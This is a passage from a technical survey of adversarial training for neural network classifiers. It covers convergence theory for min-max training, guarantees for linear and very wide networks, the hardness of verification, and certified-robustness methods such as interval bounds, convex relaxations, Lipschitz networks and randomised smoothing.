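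Alacaoglu and Kim say that the relationship between weak Minty problems and PL-type problems is poorly understood. Two quadratic functions show that neither set of guarantees contains the other. The function −θ² + 4θδ − 2δ² is strongly concave in δ, so two-timescale GDA converges, but the weak Minty condition holds only for a ≥ 0.25, which is outside the allowed range because 1/L is about 0.14. The function −½θ² + 3θδ + ½δ² satisfies the weak Minty condition within the allowed range but has no inner maximum when δ is unbounded. Zhao and colleagues also give an operator with no weak Minty solution for any a. It comes from minimising θ²δ, which is linear in δ, over θ and maximising it over δ ≤ 0.

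Most of these theorems also require a single Lipschitz constant, but a deep network's gradient can change faster as the weights grow. Choudhury (2025), in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*, lets the constant increase with the size of F and shortens extragradient's steps where F is large. For weak Minty problems, this gives convergence only from starting points near a solution.

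### Interaction dominance

Interaction dominance is a condition on second derivatives. It requires that the attacker's response adds enough curvature to make up for the loss curving downward in θ. For a suitable constant q, larger than any upward curvature of f in δ,

∇²θθ f + ∇²θδ f (qI − ∇²δδ f)⁻¹ ∇²δθ f

must have no negative eigenvalues, or must have all its eigenvalues above some positive number in the stronger version. The expression is the curvature in θ after the attacker has moved to a better δ nearby, with a penalty (q/2) times the squared distance moved. In f = −½θ² + 3θδ + ½δ² with q = 2, it equals −1 + 9/(2 − 1) = 8, so the interaction far outweighs the downward curvature. Alacaoglu and Kim note that interaction-dominant problems are among those that satisfy the weak Minty condition.

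Cheng and colleagues use the stronger version of the condition, averaged over the data, for the reversed problem in which the adversary chooses the transport map first. Their algorithm updates the weights by ordinary gradient steps and the map by proximal steps, which move each perturbed input to the best point near its current position. It reaches an approximate stationary point in about 1/ν² steps, not counting the work of solving each proximal problem. The theorem assumes that every map the algorithm produces satisfies the condition for all possible weights, which nobody can check before running it.

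A standard softmax classifier fails this stronger version, because shifting all its output biases equally has no effect. In that direction, both the curvature in θ and the interaction term are zero. A weight penalty would fix this direction but doesn't guarantee positive curvature in the others. For ReLU networks, the second derivatives also don't exist at the kinks.

### Trials on classifiers

There is very little evidence on whether extragradient, optimistic or lookahead steps improve the adversarial training of classifiers. Lookahead periodically averages the current weights with older ones. None of the papers on these methods discussed here compares the robust accuracy of a classifier trained with them to that of one trained by PGD. The closest method in practical use is free adversarial training, a form of plain GDA. A useful comparison would give every method the same number of gradient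 evaluations and test the trained classifiers with an attack such as AutoAttack.

The main experiment of Mahdavinia and colleagues trains a generative adversarial network, whose generator has five hidden units, to imitate a one-dimensional normal distribution. Optimistic GDA reduced the gradient norm faster than GDA and four other methods, but the best setting gave the optimistic correction only 1% of its usual weight, which is almost plain GDA, and training became unstable above 50%. GDA and optimistic GDA also stabilised sooner than the other methods but imitated the target distribution less well. Most convergence theorems without monotonicity guarantee only a small gradient norm, which was a poor guide to the trained model's quality in this experiment.

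## Convergence results for adversarially trained models

Theorems about particular models can guarantee more than a small gradient norm. For linear classifiers on separable data, adversarial training drives the worst-case training loss to zero and turns the weights towards a known direction. For very wide networks, it makes the loss small under whatever attack the training uses.

### Linear classifiers on separable data

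Suppose a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, with no constant term. Its distance margin is the smallest signed distance from a training input to the decision boundary, minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖w‖₂, where the sign is negative for misclassified inputs. Let γ be the largest distance margin that any such classifier achieves, and let u be the unit vector that achieves it. If the adversary uses an ℓ2 ball of radius ε < γ, then u classifies every perturbed input correctly, and multiplying u by a large enough constant brings the robust loss as close to zero as we like.

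*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) analyses gradient descent in this setting with the logistic loss. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) analyses it with the exponential loss, exp(−y(w·x)). Both use the exact worst perturbation at every step, so their results concern the true robust loss, which they prove falls as ln²t/t after t steps.

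The obstacle is the term ε‖w‖₂ in the robust loss, which has a kink at w = 0 and very high curvature nearby. Li and colleagues get around it with a short argument. If ℓᵢ is the robust exponential loss on example i, then

−∇ρ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ (yᵢxᵢ − εw/‖w‖₂)

In the inner product of this vector with u, each yᵢxᵢ contributes at least γ, and w/‖w‖₂ contributes at most 1. Hence

⟨−∇ρ(w), u⟩ ≥ (γ − ε)ρ(w) > 0

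Every step therefore increases the component of w along u, and after the first step the weights never return to the kink.

A small robust loss also implies a large distance margin. Since a misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2, every input is more than ε from the boundary once the average robust loss over n examples falls below (log 2)/n. Charles and colleagues show that adversarial training reaches this threshold in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). Ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to reach the same distance margin.

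The difference comes from the length of the weight vector. If w points along u and every example is equally close to the boundary, the robust loss is exp(−(γ − ε)‖w‖₂). With a small step size η, the length after t steps is about ln(1 + (γ − ε)²ηt)/(γ − ε). For γ = 0.5 and ηt = 10⁶, the length is 25 without an adversary and about 460 with ε = 0.49. The part of w that points away from u grows much more slowly, if at all, so a longer w lies closer to the direction u.

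With a fixed radius, the error in the direction still shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln t. Li and colleagues obtain a much faster rate, 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, by setting the radius closer to γ when the planned number of steps T is larger. Since γ is unknown before training, this result is more useful for explaining why adversarial examples help than for choosing a radius in practice. If ε exceeds γ, no classifier separates all the perturbed data, and the robust loss has a single finite minimiser. Ordinary training with a suitable penalty on ‖w‖₂ has the same minimiser.

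Charles and colleagues also study a learner who picks, in each round, any classifier that separates the training data and all the adversarial examples found so far. With only two training points in d dimensions, this learner can still have a tiny distance margin after exponentially many rounds in d. Each adversarial example rules out only classifiers that point in nearly the same direction as the one it was built against, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. As in Balcan and colleagues' game, fitting the adversarial examples perfectly can work worse than adjusting the classifier slightly in response to them.

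#### Other norms

For an ℓ∞ ball, gradient descent turns towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin among weight vectors of equal Euclidean length. This direction doesn't always withstand the largest ℓ∞ attack. For example, with one training point x = (2, 1), label +1 and ε = 0.5, gradient descent ends up in the direction (3, 1), which withstands attacks of any radius below 7/4, while the direction (1, 0) withstands attacks of any radius below 2.

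*The best algorithm for adversarial training* proposes matching the training algorithm to the attack. For linear models, steepest descent in the dual of the attack's norm converges to the classifier with the largest margin in the attack's norm, and has a better bound on its error on new data. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, so against an ℓ∞ attack, steepest descent changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative. In the example, that is always the first weight, so the method finds (1, 0).

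### Large step sizes

Li and colleagues' result for ℓ∞ attacks requires step sizes of order e^(−√d) or smaller, up to a constant in the exponent. For MNIST, where d = 784 pixels, a constant of 1 gives about 10⁻¹². For the logistic loss, Feng and Paudice prove convergence to the same direction with any constant step size. They also improve the bound on the error in the direction from 1/√(ln t) to ln ln t/ln t and show that no better rate holds in general.

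The two-point data set from the earlier worked example, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) with ε = 1/4, shows where this rate comes from. When both weights are positive, the worst-case margins are w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. Only the second point pushes w₂ upwards, and its share of the total loss shrinks as w₂ grows. Solving the equations for small steps gives w₁ ≈ 4 ln t and w₂ ≈ 4 ln ln t. The ratio w₂/w₁ therefore tends to zero, and the direction tends to (1, 0). By this estimate, the ratio is still 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

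The loss converges less reliably. It falls roughly as 1/t on any one data set, but the constants depend so strongly on the data that no rate holds for all data sets. For any number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a single training example with one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ features equal to 1/(4T²). The tiny features are smaller than ε, so the best classifier ignores them, but gradient descent can't set their weights exactly to zero and overshoots at every step. The adversary lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of these weights, which is large because there are so many. With T = 100, ε = 1 and a large step size η, the useful feature adds at most 400η to the margin and the others subtract at least 5,000η. Very small steps avoid the overshoot but make too little progress in T steps.

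On this example, the loss at step T stays above a bound that depends only on ε, whatever constant step size is used. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a large step size chosen for the number of steps can speed up its decrease from 1/T to nearly 1/T². The counterexample is extreme, since T = 100 requires 1.6 billion features, but it rules out a general guarantee of this kind for adversarial training.

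Feng and Paudice also measured the sharpness of neural networks, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the weights, with the perturbed inputs held fixed. In ordinary full-batch training, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and hovers there. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend. This pattern appeared in four kinds of network, including a residual network and a vision transformer. Small random perturbations of the data didn't produce it, so the training data changing at every step doesn't explain it alone.

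A toy problem with two weights, a and b, shows the same effect. The prediction is (a + δ)b, the target is 0, and the adversary chooses δ with |δ| ≤ ε. Without an adversary, every pair with ab = 0 is a minimum, and training with step size η from suitable starting points ends at a minimum with sharpness near 2/η. With an adversary, a minimum requires b = 0, and training ends with sharpness on the order of η + ε². For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the sharpness is about 200 without the adversary and a small multiple of 0.02 with it.

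### A two-neuron network without an adversary

For homogeneous ReLU networks, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps also tends towards weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. One might hope that ordinary training, continued for long enough, would make a network robust by itself. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, show how slowly this can happen. Their network has two neurons,

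max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

and two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The best decision boundary is x = 0, which is at distance 1 from both points. They train with the exponential loss, a fixed step size of at most 0.5 and no adversary, from weights that already classify both points correctly with a loss below 0.5. For almost all such starting weights, the distance margin approaches 1, but the shortfall shrinks only as 1/ln t.

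Each neuron eventually responds to only one of the two points. From then on, every step changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, and w₂ and b₂ by equal and opposite amounts. The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator tends to a usually nonzero constant set by the earlier weights. The denominator grows like ln t.

With w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.4 and both biases zero, the boundary starts in the best position, x = 0. For small steps, these update rules imply that training moves it to about 0.19 by ηt = 30, and that it is still at 0.08 when ηt is a million. In Smorodinsky and colleagues' simulations from a standard random initialisation, 2,368 of 10,000 runs learned to classify both points, and in about a tenth of these the numerator tended to at least 1. Such a run comes within 0.01 of the best distance margin only once w₁ − w₂ reaches about 100, which would take roughly 10⁴³ steps.

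Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is true of the last few per cent of convergence. In the worked example, the distance margin never falls much below 0.81. They expect larger networks to be no faster, since a larger network can contain the two-neuron one, but they don't prove this. The theorem also doesn't cover training on perturbed points, which speeds up convergence in linear models.

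### Wide networks near their starting weights

For wide networks, the convergence proofs rely on an approximation. If the weights θ stay close to their random starting values θ₀, then

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ⟨∇θf(θ₀, x), θ − θ₀⟩

The right side is linear in θ, so for a fixed perturbed input, any convex loss of the output is nearly convex in the weights. The loss is exactly convex when only the last layer is trained, on frozen features. In a very wide network, it is nearly convex even when the hidden layers are trained, because small changes to each neuron's weights are enough to change the output a lot. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

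The perturbations still change at every step, and PGD may return a very different one after a tiny change in the weights. The proofs handle this with online learning, the theory of making decisions when the loss function changes from round to round. Let Lₜ(θ) be the average loss of weights θ on the perturbed data that the attack produced at step t. If every Lₜ is convex with gradients no longer than G, gradient steps of size η satisfy, for any fixed weights θ*,

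(1/T) Σₜ [Lₜ(θₜ) − Lₜ(θ*)] ≤ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The proof adds up changes in squared distance, as in the proof for extragradient, and makes no assumption about how the attack generated the data. The loss under any attack is at most the worst-case loss, so Lₜ(θ*) ≤ ρ(θ*). The average loss under the training attack is therefore at most ρ(θ*) plus an error that shrinks as 1/√T for a suitable η. It remains to show that some weights θ* near θ₀ have a small robust loss.

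#### Exponential width

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to carry out this plan. Its first theorem covers ReLU networks with H trained layers of width N. After each step, the algorithm projects the weights of each layer back to within R/√N of their starting values. Within about R²H²/ν² steps, some iterate's loss under the training attack is within ν of the smallest robust loss in that region. Ignoring constants, the width must be at least R⁹H¹⁶/ν⁷ and at least d². For R = 1, H = 3 and ν = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹⁴ neurons per layer.

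This theorem doesn't guarantee that the smallest robust loss in the region is small. Gao and colleagues prove separately that it is small for two-layer networks with the activation max(0, u)², when the data lie on the unit sphere and perturbation sets with different labels don't overlap, even after a change of sign. The required width is now about (1/ν)^(d+1), which is 10⁷⁸⁵ for ν = 0.1 and inputs with as many dimensions as MNIST has pixels (d = 784). The exponential growth in d comes from approximating a general function of d variables, not from the training procedure.

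Gao and colleagues also prove that robustness needs more capacity. They measure capacity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Some networks that can fit any labels on n points have a VC dimension of order n log n. A class that can fit any labels on n separated points in d dimensions, together with the balls around them, must have a VC dimension of at least order nd. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, these values are about half a million and 150 million. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks could fit clean data but not attacked data, although real labels are far from arbitrary.

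#### Polynomial width for well-separated data

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) avoids the exponential dependence on d by assuming that the training inputs are far apart. It uses a two-layer network with ordinary ReLU activations, trains only the hidden layer and needs no projection. Inputs have length 1, and the adversary can move each by up to ε in ℓ2 distance while keeping its length at 1. Suppose every two training inputs are at least a apart, and let s = a(a − 2ε). A width polynomial in d and (n/ν)^(1/s) and a number of steps polynomial in (n/ν)^(1/s) are then enough for the loss under the training attack to fall below ν at some step.

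The proof constructs a robust function explicitly:

f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x)

Here q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is within ε of xᵢ, and close to 0 when x is at least a − ε away. For vectors of length 1, these conditions are xᵢ·x ≥ 1 − ε²/2 and xᵢ·x ≤ 1 − (a − ε)²/2. The polynomial has to drop from near 1 to near 0 between these two values, an interval of length s/2. A narrower interval needs a polynomial of higher degree, which needs a wider network. Zhang and colleagues then show that a network near its starting weights can approximate f* at every allowed input at once.

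For random inputs in high dimensions, a is about 1.22, so with ε = 0.05 the exponent 1/s is about 0.7. But the exponent grows quickly as inputs get closer together. With a = 0.3, it is about 17, and (n/ν)^(1/s) is about 10⁹⁵ for n = 50,000 and ν = 0.1. The separation condition also applies to pairs with the same label, so near-duplicate images make it harder to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the few closest examples and counting them as errors. The linear approximation also requires a very wide network. Its error is of order R²/N^(1/6), where R now limits the movement of each neuron, so even with R = 1 and a constant of 1, an error of 0.01 requires 10¹² neurons.

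#### Doubts about lazy training

Other results suggest that the lazy regime is a poor setting for robustness. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Wang and co-authors proved in 2022 that lazily trained networks remain vulnerable to attack. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) finds that a lazily trained network with large random starting weights keeps the non-robustness it had before training.

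These findings suggest that the lazy regime is at best an inefficient way to obtain a robust network. They don't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, who let the total movement of the weights grow with n/ν and widen the network to compensate.

### Two-layer networks outside the lazy regime

In 2023, Poorya Mianjy and Raman Arora proved a guarantee for two-layer networks of any width and with any starting weights, if the data are linearly separable. Their attacker maximises −ℓ(−m), a reflection of the usual surrogate loss ℓ(m), where m is the margin. For the logistic loss with two labels, both losses are largest where the margin is smallest. But when the network is confidently right, the slope of the usual loss is almost zero, while the slope of the reflected loss stays close to 1 in magnitude. Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD on the reflected loss converges, and they bound the number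 of steps for the whole of training. The restriction to linearly separable data is severe, because a linear classifier could fit such data too.

#### Convex programs

*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai et al., 2021) rewrites the whole min-max problem as a convex one, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. Each neuron is active on some training inputs and inactive on the others. For a given pattern of activity, the neuron's outputs are linear in its weights, and the weights that produce the pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per training input. The convex program has separate weights for every pattern and a penalty that sets most of them to zero.

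With an adversary, each neuron must keep its activation pattern throughout every perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball, this tightens each inequality by ε‖v‖₁, where v is the neuron's weight vector, so the constraints remain convex. The network is then linear on each ball, and the formula for linear classifiers gives its exact worst-case hinge loss. But the program excludes networks in which a neuron switches on or off inside a ball, and one of those might have a lower robust loss.

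The number of patterns is a more practical difficulty. It can reach about 10⁴⁰ with 1,000 inputs and 20 features, so Bai and colleagues sample patterns instead of listing them all. A later version, *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), contrasts this approach with earlier convex relaxations, which bound only the inner maximisation and leave the problem non-convex in the weights.

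*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) replaces ReLU with a polynomial activation and proves that the convex problem then has the same optimal value as the original adversarial training problem. It solves small cases exactly by semidefinite programming. Retraining the last two layers of deep image classifiers with these programs greatly improved their robust accuracy. The inputs to the programs were features computed by the earlier layers, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes to the pixels.

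### Which features adversarial training learns

In the lazy regime, a network's features hardly change from their random starting values. Feature-learning analyses instead assume simple data made of known features and track which ones the network learns. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) assumes that each class has two features and that "single-view" examples contain only one. The network learns one feature of each class first. Until it starts to learn the other, it misclassifies every example that contains only that other feature, with or without an attack. In this analysis, an adversarially trained network has a high probability of never learning some of these features, compared with a network trained on clean data.

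A plausible reason is that a small weight on the second feature is enough to correct clean examples, but an adversary can cancel the feature unless its weight is large. The conclusion depends on the assumed data, but it could explain why adversarially trained models have lower clean accuracy without assuming that the network is too small.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which is about training a network to imitate a robust one, also calls for analyses of training beyond the lazy regime. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) instead studies the exact course of stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks in high dimensions.

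### True worst-case loss and loss under the training attack

The theorems differ in whether they bound the true worst-case loss. Every guarantee in the table concerns the training set only.

| Result | Model | Data | Attack used in training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Linear | Separable under attack | Exact | True robust loss tends to zero |
| Feng and Paudice | Linear, any constant step | Separable under attack | Exact | True robust loss tends to zero, at no uniform rate |
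| Smorodinsky and colleagues | Two ReLU neurons | Two points | None | True distance margin approaches the best one as 1/ln t |
| Gao and colleagues | Very wide, deep ReLU | On the unit sphere | Any | Loss under that attack is close to the best robust loss nearby |
| Zhang and colleagues | Very wide, two-layer ReLU | Well separated | Any | Loss under that attack is small |
| Bai and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer | Any | Exact for the networks allowed | Smallest true robust hinge loss among those networks |

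The theorems in the rows for wide networks apply to "any" attack, which makes them general but also weak. They even cover an attack that leaves every input unchanged, in which case they guarantee only a small loss on clean data. If training uses PGD, they guarantee that PGD will fail against the trained network, but a stronger attack may still succeed. The bound covers the true worst case only if the training attack finds it. The proofs show that a truly robust network exists near the starting weights, but not that training with a weaker attack will reach it.

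Networks used in practice satisfy none of these sets of assumptions. The residual networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments have a few hundred filters per layer rather than 10¹² neurons, train all their layers and use batch normalisation. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, their robust training loss stayed well above zero, whereas the theorems for separable data and very wide networks describe training that fits every perturbed example almost perfectly.

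## What robustness the trained network is guaranteed to have

A small loss in adversarial training implies safe predictions only if the search for perturbations comes close to the true maximum loss, the network performs as well on new examples as on the training examples, and real attackers stay within the perturbation set.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Every perturbation that PGD finds belongs to the perturbation set, so its loss is a lower bound on the inner maximum. The bound can be far too low. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two ReLU neurons,

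h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and let the margin of the right label be m = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂. The clean input is (0, 0), and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 1. The worst perturbations, such as (1, 0), lower the margin from 3.5 to 1.5. But in a quarter of the box, where x₁ < −|x₂|, both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero. A PGD run that starts there never moves, and the margin it reports is still 3.5. If the constant were 1.9 instead of 3.5, the perturbation (1, 0) would cause an error and this run would miss it.

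Random restarts solve the problem here, but not always in real networks. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ1 PGD, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input. The network was reasonably robust to ℓ1 PGD, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when they added attacks that don't use gradients.

In late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, listed four published CIFAR-10 defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies of 0% to 1.35%. Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' entry had a robust accuracy of 44.0%, about two points below the result of their own PGD test, and TRADES had 53.1%, about three points below its own.

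AutoAttack also gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. For five networks on the 2020 leaderboard, their developers had found slightly stronger attacks, though none brought accuracy more than 0.06 points below AutoAttack's figure. *RobustBench*, the paper on the benchmark, invites attacks tailored to particular defences, so that new defences don't just adapt to AutoAttack.

### Why exact verification is hard

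A verifier tries to prove that the margin over every wrong class stays positive throughout the perturbation set. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, by a reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

A short version of the reduction needs only one hidden layer. Give each logical variable an input xⱼ between 0 and 1. These inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. For each clause c, let s_c be the sum of its three terms, with xⱼ for a variable and 1 − xⱼ for its negation. Then build a network with margin

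m(x) = Σ_c max(0, 1 − s_c) + Σⱼ [xⱼ − max(0, 2xⱼ − 1)]

The first sum is zero exactly when every s_c is at least 1. Each bracket equals the smaller of xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ, which is zero only if xⱼ is 0 or 1. The margin is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when x is a true-or-false assignment that satisfies every clause. A fast way to decide whether any such network's margin stays above zero would solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

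Verification is difficult in practice because some neurons can be either active or inactive within the perturbation set. Once a verifier fixes the state of each such neuron, the network is linear and the smallest margin is easy to find. But 50 such neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations of states. Modern verifiers use branch and bound, which splits on one neuron at a time and discards whole groups of cases when a quickly computed bound proves them safe.

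Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, even with these verifiers. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed up to 600 seconds per image. A seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at ε = 2/255 had 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. At 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and 0%. The verifier may have run out of time on images that are in fact robust, so the true robust accuracy of the first network could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%.

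### Training on upper bounds

Certified training makes verification easier by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound that takes the least computation comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) credits to Gowal and colleagues. IBP computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, so the ranges in each layer form a box. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, IBP maps the centre c of the input box to Wc + b and multiplies the vector of half-widths by |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

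For the two-neuron network, x₁ + x₂ has centre 0 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies between −2 and 2. Therefore h₁ lies between 0 and 2, as does h₂. The margin is at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out an error. The bound is loose because h₁ = 2 requires the input (1, 1) and h₂ = 2 requires (1, −1), so the two neurons can't both reach 2 at once.

#### The convex relaxation and its dual

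Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived a tighter bound in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017). Suppose a neuron's input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0. They replace the equation h = max(0, a) with three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The allowed pairs (a, h) form a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU. Finding the smallest margin under these constraints is a linear program. The constraints allow all the values the real network can produce, so the program's minimum is a lower bound on the network's true smallest margin.

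Solving a linear program for every example at every training step would be too slow, so Wong and Kolter use its dual. By weak duality, any feasible point of the dual gives a lower bound on the linear program's minimum, even if the point isn't optimal. They compute one feasible point in a single backward pass through the network.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper edge of each triangle is h ≤ a/2 + 1. The backward pass works as follows:

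1. The margin is 3.5 − h₁ − h₂. Substituting the upper edges gives m ≥ 1.5 − a₁/2 − a₂/2.
2. Since a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, this is m ≥ 1.5 − x₁.
3. The right side is linear in the input, so the formula for linear classifiers applies. The adversary can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1.

The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and no attack in the box succeeds. If a neuron had a positive coefficient in the margin, the bound would need a line below ReLU instead. Any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 would be valid, and Wong and Kolter choose the slope u/(u − l).

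| Method | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| PGD run that never moves | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| True worst case | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Interval bounds | −0.5 | 0.974 |

Wong and Kolter used this method to train an MNIST network and proved that its test error stays below 5.8% under any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.1.

#### Why looser bounds train better networks

Surprisingly, training on interval bounds usually gives better certified accuracy than training on tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites work that attributes this to tighter bounds being less continuous and harder to optimise. Training on interval bounds also produces networks on which those bounds are fairly tight, but it restricts the network so much that accuracy on clean images falls.

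Recent methods therefore combine the two kinds of loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α)·(loss under attack) + α·(interval-bound loss)

with α between 0 and 1. In De Palma's experiments, the best α was 0.004 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The combined loss is no longer an upper bound. In the two-neuron example with α = 0.01, the stationary PGD run gives a combined loss of 0.039, well below the true 0.201. The guarantee comes from running a verifier on the finished network.

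De Palma improves these methods by also training the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy was statistically significant. Melis and colleagues instead train the network, when under attack, to match the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. They report certified accuracies up to 5.4 points higher than with feature imitation in a common setup.

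### Certificates from Lipschitz constants and random noise

A bound on how fast the margin can change certifies robustness without tracking each neuron's range. If the margin is m and changes by at most K per unit of Euclidean distance, no perturbation shorter than m/K can bring it to zero. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid K. In the two-neuron network, each linear layer stretches distances by at most √2 and ReLU doesn't stretch them at all, so K = 2 and the certified radius is 3.5/2 = 1.75. No larger radius is possible, because the margin is zero at (1.75, 0).

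The product is tight here because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In most networks, the product greatly overestimates K. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore build a network mainly from orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances, and from shifts and absolute values, which never increase them. Previous methods of keeping matrices orthogonal were too slow for large networks. Hu and colleagues update the matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices, using an approximation that takes little compute and works when the steps are small, and scale the network to two billion parameters.

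Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), works with any classifier. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most common prediction. Suppose the base classifier predicts class A on noisy copies of x with probability p > ½. Of all regions that contain the noisy copy with probability p, the one whose probability falls fastest as x moves is a half-space. After a move of length r, the probability of class A is therefore at least

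Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is above ½ as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64.

Since p is unknown, the method estimates a lower bound on it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same prediction, then with 99.9% confidence p is above 0.993, and the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91. The certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong, and it applies to the smoothed classifier rather than to the original network.

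Smoothing has performed well on large images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying the images.

### A certificate for the average loss

Sinha and colleagues' certificate bounds the average loss when the whole data distribution changes. By duality, if the average of ½‖δ‖² is at most r, the worst average loss is at most βr plus the average penalised maximum. Gradient ascent can compute this bound accurately if the inner problem is strongly concave. The bound is exact when r equals the average of ½‖δ‖² over the perturbations that solve the penalised problem.

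For the linear classifier with w = (2, 1) and β = 2.5, those perturbations have lengths 0.34 and 0.25, so r is about 0.045. The average loss at the perturbed points is 0.404, and no perturbation of the data with an average transport cost of at most r can raise the average loss above that. To extend the bound from the training data to the population, Sinha and colleagues add a term that depends on the model's complexity and shrinks as 1/√n. The extended bound holds with high probability.

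This certificate doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is robust. With 100 training points, an average budget of 0.045 is enough to move a single point by a distance of 3 if the others don't move. The certificate also fails for ReLU networks, because gradient ascent may not find the penalised maximum.

| Certificate | What it covers | Perturbations | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, triangle relaxation, branch and bound | One prediction | Usually an ℓ∞ ball | Certain |
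| Lipschitz constant | One prediction | Usually an ℓ2 ball | Certain |
| Randomised smoothing | One prediction of the smoothed classifier | ℓ2 ball | A chosen confidence level |
| Sinha and colleagues | Average loss | Any change in the data within an average budget | Certain for the training data, highly probable for the population |

### From training examples to new ones

Certifying that a network is robust on every training example doesn't guarantee that it is robust on new inputs. A verifier can check a new input after training, but success proves only that the prediction is constant around that input, and the prediction could still be wrong. Estimating how often new predictions are both correct and robust requires labelled test data or a generalisation bound.

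#### Why robust learning needs more data

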